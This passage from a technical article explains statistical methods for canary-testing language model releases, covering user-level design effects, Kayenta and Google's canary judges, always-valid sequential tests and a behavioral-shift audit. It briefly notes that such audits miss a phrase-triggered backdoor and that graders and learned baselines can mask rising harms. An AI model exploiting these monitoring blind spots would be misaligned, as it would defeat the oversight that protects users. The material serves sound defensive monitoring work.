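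Server routing can skew the comparison even when the groups were drawn well. Anthropic uses "sticky" routing, which tends to send follow-up requests to the server that handled the first. In August 2025, a bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers, and sticky routing meant that some of them got bad answers repeatedly. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the first two are shares of Sonnet 4 requests and the third is a share of Claude Code users. Still, a fault that affects a small share of requests can reach many users and affect a few of them repeatedly.

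Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and another of that summer's faults corrupted answers only on TPUs, which Google designs. If a canary ran only on TPUs while the control ran on all three, a hardware fault would look like a regression in the model. Both groups should run on the same mix of chips.

### The cost of assigning whole users

The sample sizes in the earlier section assumed independent conversations. A user who asks about self-harm on Monday is more likely than a stranger to ask about it on Tuesday, so ten conversations from one person contain less information than ten from different people. The design effect measures how much less:

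design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

In this formula, m is the number of graded conversations per user and r is the correlation between two conversations from the same user. The formula comes from adding up variances. If each conversation's outcome has variance v, a user's total over m independent conversations has variance mv. Correlation adds r × v for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of conversations, so the total's variance becomes mv × (1 + (m − 1)r).

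For a rare harm, r is approximately the chance that a second conversation from the same user is flagged, given that the first one was. If that chance is 5% and each user has 10 graded conversations, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000 takes about 270,000 conversations per group instead of 186,000. If the chance is 30%, as it might be for a behavior that a few people provoke daily, the design effect is 3.7 and detecting the same doubling takes about 690,000 conversations per group.

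Heavy users increase the design effect. Suppose 90% of users have 5 conversations and 10% have 55, so the average is still 10. The m in the formula should then be the sum of the squared counts divided by the sum of the counts, or 32.5. With r at 5%, the design effect rises to about 2.6. A team that ignored the design effect would underestimate its standard error by a factor of 1.6, and its false alarm rate would be about 15% instead of 5%.

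The team can correct for this in the analysis by treating the user as the unit. It counts each user's conversations and flagged outputs, then calculates the standard error from the variation between users. It can estimate r in advance from the old model's logs. It can also reduce m by spreading the same grading budget over more users, though this exposes more people to the new model.

Randomly assigning individual conversations, rather than users, to the two groups avoids the design effect when testing whether the models differ at all. A heavy user's flagged conversations are then split between the groups at random, so the coin-toss reasoning from the first section still holds.

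### Checking that the groups match the planned split

Before comparing behavior, the team should check that each group is the size it planned. For example, a team might plan two equal groups but get 100,000 users in the control group and 98,400 in the canary group, a gap of only 1.6%. If each of the 198,400 users had an even chance of landing in either group, the expected canary count would be 99,200, with a standard error of about 223 (half the square root of the total). The actual count is 800 lower, or 3.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 3,000 tries, so something is removing users from the canary group.

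Users may be missing because the new model is slow on long requests and some give up before the system logs an answer, or because the logging software drops responses in an unfamiliar format. In either case, the missing users are unlikely to be typical, and their absence could hide an increase in a rare harm. If 10 users in 100,000 normally receive a harmful answer, 10 extra cases among the 1,600 missing users would be enough to hide a doubling of that rate.

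The check should count whatever the team assigned at random. If it assigned users, a difference in the number of conversations doesn't prove a fault, because a more engaging model may bring people back more often. The team should also use a strict significance threshold, such as 0.001, because it runs the check on every release and on very large samples. When the check fails, the comparison is unreliable until someone finds the cause. The quickest way to find it is to count both groups at each step, from assignment through serving and logging to grading, and see where the counts diverge. Counting at the grading step would also reveal a grader that returns empty scores more often for one model.

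### How Kayenta judges a canary

Kayenta automates the comparison for ordinary software. For each metric, it collects one time series from the baseline and one from the canary, such as the average response time in each minute. Davidovich and Chamley advise collecting at least 50 points per metric, which can take several hours. A component called the judge then follows four steps, described in Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*.

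1. Validation. The judge deals with missing values, either dropping them (the default) or replacing them with zero, which makes sense for an error counter that records nothing when there are no errors. A metric left with no data gets the label Nodata. If half or more of the metrics are Nodata, the canary fails.
2. Cleaning. If the owner asks for it, the judge removes outliers. By default it drops only values more than three times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the data) beyond that middle half, and never anything between the 1st and 99th percentiles.
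3. Comparison. The judge runs a Mann-Whitney test on each metric and labels it Pass, High or Low.
4. Scoring. It combines the labels into a score from 0 to 100.

The Mann-Whitney test works on ranks and doesn't assume a bell curve. The estimated shift is the median difference across all possible pairs of one canary value and one baseline value. The judge also calculates a 98% confidence interval for the shift, and it labels the metric High only if the whole interval lies above a tolerance band. The band extends a quarter of the estimated shift on either side of zero, so if the canary's responses are an estimated 40 milliseconds slower, the band is ±10 milliseconds. An interval from 15 to 65 milliseconds then gets High, and one from 5 to 75 gets Pass.

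Because the band shrinks with the shift, it screens out uncertain differences more than small ones. A slowdown of 1 millisecond with an interval from 0.8 to 1.2 milliseconds would also count as High. To ignore small differences, the owner sets a minimum ratio between the two averages, such as 1.2. The default of 1.0 imposes no minimum. A difference that exceeds the minimum ratio still counts only if its interval lies entirely outside the band. In one of Spinnaker's examples, latency rises by 23%, above the allowed 20%, but the metric passes because the data are too noisy.

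A metric group's score is the percentage of its metrics that got Pass, so 9 out of 10 gives 90. The final score is a weighted average of the group scores, and the owner chooses the weights. If the final score is above the upper threshold, the canary passes and the release continues. If it is below the lower threshold, the canary fails. A score between the two is marginal, and the decision can go to a person. The owner can also mark a metric as critical. If a critical metric gets High or Low and exceeds its own limit, the final score becomes zero.

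Kayenta is still in use. Spinnaker's notes for release 2026.3.0 add the ClickHouse database as a source of canary metrics, and Argo Rollouts' *Kayenta* shows how another deployment tool can run a canary and a baseline for an hour, then call Kayenta to compare them. Other companies build their own tools. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, CloudKitchens reports that canaries blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in the third quarter of 2025, but it doesn't say how many of these other tests would have caught.

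### Google's Canary Analysis Service

The service that Davidovič and Beyer described in 2018 combined results more strictly. It ran a set of checks on each canary and control pair and failed the whole evaluation if any check failed. It returned PASS, FAIL, or NONE if it couldn't reach a verdict. Its developers left out p-values and confidence scores so that release tools would not each have different rules for acting on them.

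Failing on any check would by itself cause constant false alarms, so the service learned from past releases which checks usually failed for a given program and ignored those failures. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that if an engineer keeps retrying a release with a real fault, the service eventually treats the fault as normal. They also report cases where users disregarded a correct failure and pushed a broken release.

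The service now runs throughout Google Cloud's releases. Google Cloud updates its locations in waves, starting with a few, and waits at each step so that problems that develop slowly have time to appear. A release typically takes a week. If any health signal fails, the service's owners get an alert and the release pauses or rolls back. After the release, Google Cloud also monitors groups of similar customers separately, since a fault can hurt one group while the overall figures look normal.

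### What carries over to model behavior

These systems use a concurrent control, a fresh baseline, a short list of metrics and a rule written in advance, and this design carries over well to model releases. Their statistical methods mostly don't carry over, because they were built for metrics that have a meaningful value every minute.

If a grader flags 10 outputs a day in the baseline and 100 in the canary, the canary has a tenfold regression. But with one value per minute, at least 99% of the baseline's 1,440 daily values are zero, as are about 93% of the canary's. Most pairs compare zero with zero, so the median difference is zero and a Mann-Whitney test on these series finds no shift. The metric would get Pass, even though the daily totals clearly differ. For rare labeled events, the team should compare totals directly, using the coin-toss calculation or a test that treats each user as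 a unit. Even 10 against 20 would be just significant at the 5% level in a single planned look, though a team that checks every day needs the always-valid tests in the next section.

Google's 2018 service had a related weakness. It compared canary and control only in relative terms, such as "no more than 5% higher". Davidovič and Beyer write that this works extremely badly when a value is typically zero.

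Kayenta's score can also hide a severe harm. Suppose ten system metrics with a combined weight of 60 all pass, and eight behavior metrics with a combined weight of 40 all pass except unsafe self-harm answers, which is rated High. The behavior group scores 87.5, and the total is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 87.5 = 95, above a pass mark of 90. The score would be the same whether unsafe self-harm answers had risen by half or fiftyfold. Severe harms belong outside the average, as critical metrics in Kayenta or as checks that each block the release, as in Google's service. Each then needs a stricter limit on false alarms. The team also shouldn't let software learn to ignore these harms. If each new model fabricated slightly more facts than the last, software that learned from past releases would treat the increase as normal.

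Missing data is riskier for graders than for servers. When a grader breaks and returns nothing, Kayenta by default labels the metric Nodata and leaves it out of the score, and a metric group containing only Nodata metrics scores 100. If the owner has configured Kayenta to replace missing values with zero, a grader that breaks for both the canary and the control produces identical zeros, and the metric passes. Every behavior metric should use Kayenta's setting that treats missing data as a failure.

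A Pass counts the same toward the score whether the test could have detected a 10% increase or would have missed a tripling, so the team should record the smallest detectable increase next to each result.

### Why early access is not a controlled test

Developers sometimes use a staged release, giving a new model first to selected customers such as large companies or security researchers. This limits the damage a faulty model can do, and experienced users can find faults that no grader is looking for. But because the developer chose these users or they volunteered, they already differ from everyone else before they use the new model.

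Suppose the old model gives unsafe self-harm answers at a rate of 4 per 100,000 across all users, but only 1 per 100,000 among business customers, who rarely raise the subject. The developer gives these customers a new model that doubles their rate to 2 per 100,000. That is still half the general rate, so a comparison with everyone else makes the regression look like an improvement. A larger early-access group drawn from the same customers would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Comparing the customers' rate with their own earlier rate avoids this error but brings back the problems of a before-and-after comparison.

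A developer can randomize within early access, for instance by giving the new model to half of the customers who asked for it and making the rest wait. But if it assigns whole companies, the design effect becomes very large. With 40 companies of 50,000 conversations each, even a correlation of 0.001 between conversations in the same company gives a design effect of 51, so two million conversations carry about as much information as 39,000 independent ones. Randomizing the users inside each company avoids most of that loss. This gives a fair comparison of the two models for that kind of customer, but the developer still needs a separate canary for the general public.

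## Testing continuously without piling up false alarms

A matched control group makes the comparison fair, but the team still has to decide when to make it. The sample sizes calculated earlier assume a single comparison, made after a number of conversations fixed in advance. In practice, teams check a canary daily or hourly.

### How repeated looks inflate a 5% test

Suppose two models behave identically, and a team tests for a difference in either direction at the 5% level. It tests five times, with the same amount of new data each time, and stops at the first significant result. Its false alarm rate is about 14%. This is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones.

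| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

A team that never stopped looking would eventually get a false alarm for certain.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated an extreme case of repeated testing. They drew two groups from the same distribution and ran a significance test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Over 100 simulations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, raised 64 false alarms, and the Mann-Whitney test, which Kayenta uses, raised 57. An always-valid test on the same data raised none. Repeated testing was a practical problem at Netflix, where Lindon and his colleagues worked, because developers ran Kayenta's tests several times during a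 canary to catch regressions early.

### Wald's likelihood-ratio test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a test for data that arrive one observation at a time. The team states two exact hypotheses, such as "the harm rate is unchanged" and "the harm rate has doubled", and keeps a running score called the likelihood ratio:

score = probability of the data if there is a regression / probability of the data if there is none

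The score starts at 1 and changes with each observation. If the team declares a regression when the score reaches 20, its false alarm rate is at most 5%. This is because every sequence of data that takes the score to 20 is at least 20 times as probable with the regression as without it. The probabilities of all those sequences add up to at most 1 with the regression, so they add up to at most 1/20 without it.

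Wald's test also has a lower limit, at which the team stops and concludes that there is no regression of the stated size. If that limit is 0.2 and there is a real regression of that size, the score will fall to 0.2 at most 20% of the time, by the same argument in reverse. The team doesn't have to choose a sample size in advance, because the test stops when the score reaches either limit.

Two exact hypotheses are easy to state in some problems. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when to stop sampling answers from a language model, by testing whether new answers agree with the leading one well over or well under half the time. Stating them is harder for a canary because nobody knows the old model's exact harm rate, which also changes with the time of day, or how large the regression might be.

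### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process generalizes Wald's score. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) defines it as a sequence of non-negative numbers that, if there is no regression, has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, even one that depends on the data.

A test that allows continuous checking is usually explained as a series of bets. The team starts with 1 unit of money and bets, on each new observation, that there is a regression. If there is none, the odds are fair and no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a regression. The team can change its bet after every observation, as long as it places each bet before seeing the result.

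Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, guarantees that if there is no regression, the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm threshold of 1/0.05 = 20 therefore keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%. To see why, suppose 1,000 teams each start with 1 unit, make fair bets on a model with no regression, and stop if they reach 20. If more than 50 teams were expected to reach 20, those teams alone would be expected to hold more than 1,000 units. But fair bets can't raise the expected total above the initial 1,000.

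The inequality covers the whole run of the test, so it holds however often the team checks the score. A team can also stop at a score of 8, decide a week later that the score was high enough to worry about, and resume from 8 with new data.

### A test for rare harms

In *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek give a test for events such as software errors that does not require knowing the underlying rate. It uses only the flagged outputs and the group each came from.

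Suppose the canary handles a share c of the graded conversations, and both models currently produce flagged outputs at rate r. The chance that the next flagged output comes from the canary is then:

c × r / (c × r + (1 − c) × r) = c

The rate r cancels, so with no regression, the chance that a flagged output came from the canary equals the canary's share of the traffic. If something like the role-play craze in the previous section raises the rate for both models, flagged outputs arrive faster, but the canary's share of them stays the same. Lindon and Malek take this idea from Wald's example of two people firing different guns at a target at the same moment. The wind changes between shots, but it affects both guns equally, so comparing their hits is still fair.

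If the new model's rate is k times the old one's, the canary's chance rises to kc / (kc + 1 − c). With equal groups and a doubling, it rises from 1/2 to 2/3. To bet on a doubling, the team multiplies the score by the ratio of the two probabilities:

- flagged output from the canary: (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3
- flagged output from the control: (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

With no regression, the average multiplier is (4/3 + 2/3) / 2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the first four flagged outputs come from the canary, canary, control and canary, in that order, the score goes from 1 to 1.33, then to 1.78, 1.19 and 1.58.

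If the rate has doubled, on average two of every three flagged outputs come from the canary and one comes from the control. Together, the three multiply the score by 4/3 × 4/3 × 2/3, or about 1.185. The score reaches 20 after about 17.6 such sets of three, or about 53 flagged outputs. If the old rate is 10 per 100,000 conversations and the new rate is 20, every 100,000 conversations in each group produce 30 flagged outputs, so 53 take about 177,000 conversations per group.

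If nothing has changed, a typical pair of flagged outputs has one from each group, which multiplies the score by 8/9. The score falls to Wald's lower limit of 0.2 after about 27 flagged outputs, and the team can stop with at most a 20% chance of having missed a doubling.

### How the traffic split affects detection

With unequal groups, the same reasoning gives a multiplier of k / (kc + 1 − c) for a canary event and 1 / (kc + 1 − c) for a control event. If the canary gets 1% of the traffic and the control gets the rest, a bet on doubling multiplies the score by 1.98 for each canary event and by 0.99 for each control event. A control event barely changes the score because 99% of flagged outputs should come from the control even without a regression.

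The table shows how many flagged outputs and conversations it takes, on average, to detect a doubling from 10 per 100,000.

| Canary's share of graded conversations | Flagged outputs | Canary conversations | Control conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53 | 177,000 | 177,000 |
| 20% | 61 | 102,000 | 410,000 |
| 10% | 98 | 89,000 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 793 | 79,000 | 7.8 million |

With a larger control group, fewer people have to use the new model before the alarm goes off. With equal groups, the canary produces about 18 more harmful responses by then than the old model would have, compared with about 8 more when the canary is 1% and everyone else is the control. On the service with 10 million responses a day, a 1% canary produces 100,000 a day, and using everyone else as the control shortens detection from almost two days to less than one.

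Control users receive the old model anyway, so a larger control sample only adds grading. But going from nine control conversations per canary conversation to 99 means grading almost ten times as many conversations, and it reduces the number of canary conversations needed by only about 10,000. A team that pays for each graded response should probably stop at around ten to one.

The multipliers depend on the canary's current share of the *graded* conversations. If the team widens the canary from 1% to 5%, or grades a different fraction of the control group, it has to change the multipliers from that moment, but the score carries over.

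### When the size of the increase is unknown

A bet on doubling also wins if the harm has more than doubled. If the rate rises tenfold, from 10 to 100 per 100,000, about ten in eleven flagged outputs come from the canary. The score then reaches 20 after about 13 flagged outputs, or roughly 12,000 conversations per group.

The test is poor at detecting small increases in the rate of flagged outputs. With groups of equal size, the score tends to grow only if more than 58.5% of flagged outputs come from the canary, which corresponds to an increase of about 41%. If the true increase is 20%, the score drifts towards zero and the test will probably never raise an alarm.

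Grader errors make this worse. In the earlier example, false flags made a doubling of real harm look like an 8% rise, so a bet on doubling would lose steadily. With the second, stricter grader, the apparent rise was 62%, and the same bet would win. The team should bet on the increase it expects to see in flagged outputs, which is smaller than the increase in real harm.

The test can also split its starting unit over several bets, for example a third on a 25% increase, a third on a doubling and a third on a tenfold increase, and add up the three fortunes. The total is still an e-process, because the sum of fair bets is fair. If the rate has doubled, the total reaches 20 at the latest when the doubling bet has multiplied by 60. That takes about 72 flagged outputs, compared with 53 if the whole unit were on a doubling.

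Lindon and Malek spread the money over every possible share at once, which statisticians call a mixture. In the simplest version, which treats all shares as equally plausible at the start, each bet follows from the counts so far. With equal groups, the multiplier for a canary event is:

((canary events so far + 1) / (all events so far + 2)) / (1/2)

The mixture score is still 1 after the first flagged output. If the first eight flagged outputs all come from the canary, the score rises to 28, past the threshold of 20, and the team can stop. A bet on doubling would need eleven in a row. The mixture is slower when the increase is moderate. If exactly two-thirds of flagged outputs come from the canary, the mixture reaches 20 after 90 flagged outputs, 60 of them from the canary, while the bet on doubling reaches it after 54, with 36 from the canary.

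The false alarm limit holds for any mixture, but with a poor choice the test needs more data. Lindon and Malek recommend the uniform mixture for finding large changes, and one concentrated near the no-regression share for finding small ones. A canary with 1% of the traffic should not use the uniform mixture. If the first 50 flagged outputs all come from the control group, which is unremarkable at that split, the uniform score falls to about 1/31, and the test has to make up that loss before it can raise an alarm. The bet on doubling would fall only to about 0.6. Spreading the money over plausible increases, as with the three bets above, avoids the problem.

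### Confidence sequences

After an alarm, the team needs to know how much worse the new model is. The team can estimate this with a confidence sequence, a range for the true value that is recalculated as data arrive. A 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the test, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one planned moment.

To build a confidence sequence, the team tests every possible increase, not only "no change". For each one, it calculates a score for the evidence against it, and it keeps the increases that score below 20. If the new model has 60 events and the old model has 30, in groups of equal size, the uniform mixture gives a range from almost exactly 1.0 to 4.2 times the old rate. An ordinary confidence interval on the same counts runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

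Developers can use the same range to decide when to stop a test that finds nothing. If there is no regression, a test that stops only for an alarm has at least a 95% chance of running forever. Lindon and colleagues therefore let developers set a tolerance, a difference too small to care about, and stop when the whole confidence sequence lies within it. This takes a lot of data when the harm is rare. If both models produce 10 flagged outputs per 100,000 and the team wants to rule out a 50% increase, the uniform mixture needs about 270 flagged outputs, or 1.4 million conversations per group.

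*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses a similar tolerance to decide whether an update improved a model's accuracy, reduced it or did neither. Both versions answer a fixed pool of prompts, a language model judges every answer, and people then label one prompt at a time until the evidence is conclusive. Four bets run in parallel, each with a limit of 2/α, and the chance of a wrong decision is at most α whenever the labeling stops. The method suits replay better than a live canary because it needs both models' answers to the same prompts.

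They also found that the standard way of choosing which prompts to label needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. That approach favors prompts the judge is unsure about and gives each label more weight the less likely its prompt was to be chosen. It rarely picks a prompt on which the judge is 99% confident, so a surprising label there would carry a very large weight. The bettor can't risk more than it has, so it has to keep every bet small in case that happens. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by labeling each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far its true outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. Their method needed the fewest labels in simulations and on two public datasets. A canary team that samples one in 20 borderline responses, and counts each harmful one as 20, faces the same constraint on its bets.

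### What always-valid testing costs

The alternatives to an always-valid test are a single look at a fixed sample size and a group-sequential design, which clinical trials often use. In the latter, the team plans a few looks at the data and applies a stricter threshold at each. With five evenly spaced looks, for example, testing at about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. Another version is extremely strict at the first look and tests at about 4% at the last, so it needs only about 3% more data than a single look but rarely stops early. Later variants let the team change when the looks happen, but the team must still fix the total amount of data in advance.

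The next table compares the three for equal groups, an old rate of 10 per 100,000 and a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Test | Conversations per group for 80% power against a doubling | When it would catch a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 186,000 | 186,000 |
| Five planned looks, same threshold | about 230,000 | about 46,000 (the first look) |
| Always-valid, betting on a doubling | about 260,000 | about 12,000 |

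For a true doubling, the always-valid test stops after about 177,000 conversations on average, slightly fewer than the fixed test uses. Half of the tests finish within about 140,000 conversations, but one in five needs more than 260,000. A team limited to 186,000 would detect the doubling about 64% of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed test.

Continuous testing requires stronger evidence than a single planned look. For example, a split of 20 flagged outputs to 10 is just significant in that single look, but its always-valid score is about 5.5, well below the required score of 20.

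Continuous testing can require more extra data for other kinds of measurements. Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions of a measurement, such as loading time, by drawing a band of uncertainty around each group's curve. With 1,000 observations and a 5% error limit, the ordinary band extends 4.3 percentage points on either side of the curve, and their always-valid band extends 8.7. The always-valid band would need about four times as much data to be as narrow as the ordinary one.

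This tradeoff is worthwhile when a large regression could do serious harm within hours, or when the team can't commit to looking only on schedule. A group-sequential design is more efficient for a team that has fixed the canary's length and will stick to five looks. If that team gets a borderline result at the last look and extends the canary for another week, the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds.

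### How clustered events break the guarantee

The test for rare harms assumes that each flagged output is randomly assigned to one of the two groups, independently of the others. This assumption fails when the team assigns whole users and a user produces several flagged outputs, because those outputs all land in the same group.

A single user can cause a false alarm. If someone in the canary group provokes eleven flagged outputs in an afternoon, a bet that the flag rate has doubled multiplies the score by (4/3)¹¹, or about 24, and the team would declare a regression.

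Smaller clusters cause the same problem more gradually. Suppose flagged outputs always come in pairs from the same user. Each pair multiplies the score by 16/9 if the user is in the canary group and by 4/9 otherwise. With no regression, the two cases are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1.11 instead of 1. With groups of three it is 1.33. Because these averages are above 1, the bets are no longer fair and Ville's inequality no longer limits the false alarm rate.

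The simplest fix is to count only each user's first flagged output. If there is no regression, the probability that the next user counted is in the canary group equals the canary's share of users, so the bets are fair again. If the team assigned conversations instead of users, it should count only the first flagged output in each conversation. Counting users can miss a regression in which the new model gives the same people five harmful answers instead of one, so the team should also compare total flagged outputs at the end, using the user-level standard error from the previous section.

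Slow grading can produce an artificial cluster too. If the graders finish the canary group's Tuesday conversations before starting on the control group's, the score could pass 20 before any of the control group's flagged outputs are counted. The team should sort flagged outputs by when the models wrote them and count them only up to the latest time for which it has graded both groups.

Changing what the test measures also ends the guarantee. If the team replaces its grader halfway through, the outputs flagged before and after the change no longer count the same thing. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) deals with a similar case, in which a benchmark gains new questions during a comparison of models. Its method starts a new score at each update and divides the error limit among the versions. In a simulation with three versions, the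 restarted test was weaker right after each update but later overtook a test that had kept the original questions, because the larger benchmark supplied more evidence. A new grader brings no such gain unless it is better than the old one, so it is usually more efficient to regrade the old conversations and rerun the test from the beginning, dividing the error limit in the same way.

### Netflix's tests and their adoption elsewhere

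In one of two canaries of Netflix's viewing software that Lindon and colleagues report, the new version increased the delay between pressing play and the video starting. The always-valid test compared the whole distribution of delays, because a few very long waits can drive users away without changing the average much. Its p-value fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the confidence sequence put the increase in the median delay between 11 and 255 milliseconds, so the test had established that the delay was longer, but the size of the increase was still uncertain.

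In the second canary, a bug stopped videos from playing on several device types. Netflix logs each successful start, and the test compared the time between starts in the two groups. It detected the problem after 11.08 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier method, based on fixed-sample tests, would have taken 30 minutes or longer to detect either problem.

That test of gaps assumes that their distribution doesn't change during the canary. This is reasonable over 11 seconds, but Lindon and colleagues warn that it probably fails for events that accumulate slowly, such as starts on a rarely used device, because usage changes over the day. For these events, they suggest the test based on which group each event came from. Rare harms in a language model also accumulate slowly, so the same advice applies.

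Lindon and Malek applied that test to successful video starts in a Netflix canary and, in less than a second, detected a fault that would have affected about 60% of devices. In an experiment on Netflix's signup page, which counted completed signups, the team could use the method to pick a winner after about one week instead of nine. The test can also check whether users are split between groups as planned. In one illustration, a team planned to split users 10%, 40% and 50% between three groups, but a bug made the real split 10%, 30% and 60%. The test detected the mismatch after 144 users, early enough for a team to fix such a bug before it spoils the whole canary.

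Netflix's tests took seconds because its events arrive quickly. A canary that produces 20 flagged outputs a day would need days to collect the same number of events.

Uber uses a sequential likelihood-ratio test to automatically expand or reverse the rollout of changes to its apps. The system compares crashes, frozen screens and steps such as requesting a trip, and looks for differences larger than a threshold set for each metric. If it finds none by a planned sample size, it treats the change as safe. In Uber's example, a metric averaging about 0.8 needs roughly 18,000 users in the two groups combined to rule out a 3% change with 90% confidence. The company reports thousands of automatic rollouts and says the system doubled the speed at which it releases features.

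LaunchDarkly, which sells release-control software, switched its automatic regression checks from Bayesian statistics to sequential testing in January 2026. Cook (2026) explains in *Sequential Testing for Guarded Releases* that repeated checks had been triggering false alarms as customers ran longer rollouts and tracked more metrics. He describes the new checks as less sensitive by design and sometimes slower.

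### Detecting a shift in a language model's behavior

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) applies betting to the outputs of language models. Two models answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example on toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches which scores are more typical of one model than the other, then bets on the next batch. The bets stay fair because the network trains only on earlier data.

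The test has a tolerance, ε, for changes too small to matter. For each prompt, the score is multiplied by:

(1 + network's value for the old model's answer − network's value for the new model's answer) / e^ε

Dividing by e^ε at every bet, with ε = 0.0038, reduces the score by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so the network has to find a difference larger than the tolerance to offset the reduction. If the true difference is within the tolerance, the score can't grow on average, and the false alarm rate stays within its limit.

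In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers, and saved ten versions of each along the way. They compared each version with the original on prompts designed to draw out toxic text, setting ε to zero and limiting false alarms to 5%. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples to detect the more altered versions.

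They also compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. Across 72 runs, their test raised one false alarm, and a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test repeated after every batch raised four. A difference of three alarms is weak evidence that their test is better. Netflix's simulation shows the effect of repeated testing much more clearly.

In a second experiment, which examined the tolerance ε, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of tasks unrelated to safety. All five versions became more toxic. One, trained partly on describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version that someone else had deliberately made less likely to refuse. With ε at 0.0038, the difference that changing only the sampling settings produced, the test detected all five versions in every run of 4,000 samples. As they raised ε towards 0.076, the detection rate fell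 to zero.

In the translation experiment, they set ε to how much Llama 3's translations changed when examples were added to the prompt, and then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a model trained for many languages. Aya averaged 0.297 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and Llama 3 averaged 0.168. The test detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. With larger versions of the two models, adding examples changed Llama's translations more, so ε was about eight times higher. The test then found no difference greater than ε in 600 samples. Two teams that choose ε differently can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

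### Why hundreds of prompts are not enough for rare harms

Richter and colleagues could detect changes within hundreds of prompts because almost every answer gave the test some information. Each translation gets a BLEU score, and each continuation of a provocative prompt gets a toxicity score, so a general shift shows up quickly. If a harm occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, 1,000 ordinary prompts have about a one in ten chance of producing a case. Harmless answers get the same score whichever model wrote them, so they give the test no information.

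The tolerance can also hide large relative increases in rare harms. For a behavior that a grader labels only yes or no, the test's measure of distance cannot exceed the difference between the two models' rates. With ε at 0.0038, the test treats any rise smaller than 380 per 100,000 as no change. An increase in unsafe self-harm answers from 4 to 300 per 100,000 would be within the tolerance. For rare harms, the team should set its tolerance as a ratio, such as "no more than 1.5 times the old rate".

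Richter and colleagues say the test isn't designed for isolated changes, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only when a particular phrase appears. When they added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more samples but eventually reached the same detection rate.

Their test works well for replay and for behaviors whose scores vary from answer to answer, such as toxicity, length or translation quality. For unsafe self-harm answers, which GPT-5.4 gives at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, the test on flagged outputs is better. Detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 480,000 conversations in each of two equal groups.

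## Telling a change in the model from a change in the traffic

Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1 of every 100,000 coding requests and 50 of every 100,000 personal conversations, and personal conversations make up 10% of its traffic. The overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9 per 100,000. During the holidays, personal conversations rise to 20% of traffic. The overall rate becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 10.8 per 100,000, an increase of 83%, although the model hasn't changed.

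A significance test doesn't protect the team here. The sample-size formula given earlier implies that about 430,000 conversations from each period would give an 80% chance of declaring a regression. More data would make the team more certain of that conclusion. The increase still matters because more people are receiving harmful answers, but rolling back to a model with the same two rates wouldn't reverse it.

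### Splitting the difference into rates and shares

The overall rate is the sum, over all kinds of request, of each kind's share of traffic times its harm rate. A difference between two periods therefore has two parts:

rate part = sum of (new rate − old rate) × average share

share part = sum of (new share − old share) × average rate

Each average is over the two periods, and the two parts add up exactly to the total difference. Demographers use the same arithmetic to compare death rates in countries with young and old populations. In the holiday example, the rate part is zero and the share part is −0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 4.9, the entire increase.

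The two parts can also cancel. Suppose the holidays end, and in the same week the developer releases a new model that is about twice as harmful in personal conversations:

| | Before: share, rate per 100,000 | After: share, rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests | 80%, 1 | 90%, 1 |
| Personal conversations | 20%, 50 | 10%, 99 |
| All traffic | 10.8 | 10.8 |

The rate part is 49 × 0.15 = +7.35 and the share part is 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 74.5 = −7.35. The two cancel, so a team that watched only the overall rate would see no change.

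Averaging the old and new shares is a compromise. The rate part is 9.8 with the old shares, which is how much worse the new model would have been for last month's users, and 4.9 with the new shares, which is how much worse the model is for this month's users. A team should decide which of these it wants before looking at the numbers.

The split also needs enough data on each kind of request. Detecting the rise from 50 to 99 takes about 38,000 personal conversations from each period. Unless the team can pick out the personal conversations first, it would have to grade about 190,000 conversations of all kinds from before the release and 385,000 from after it.

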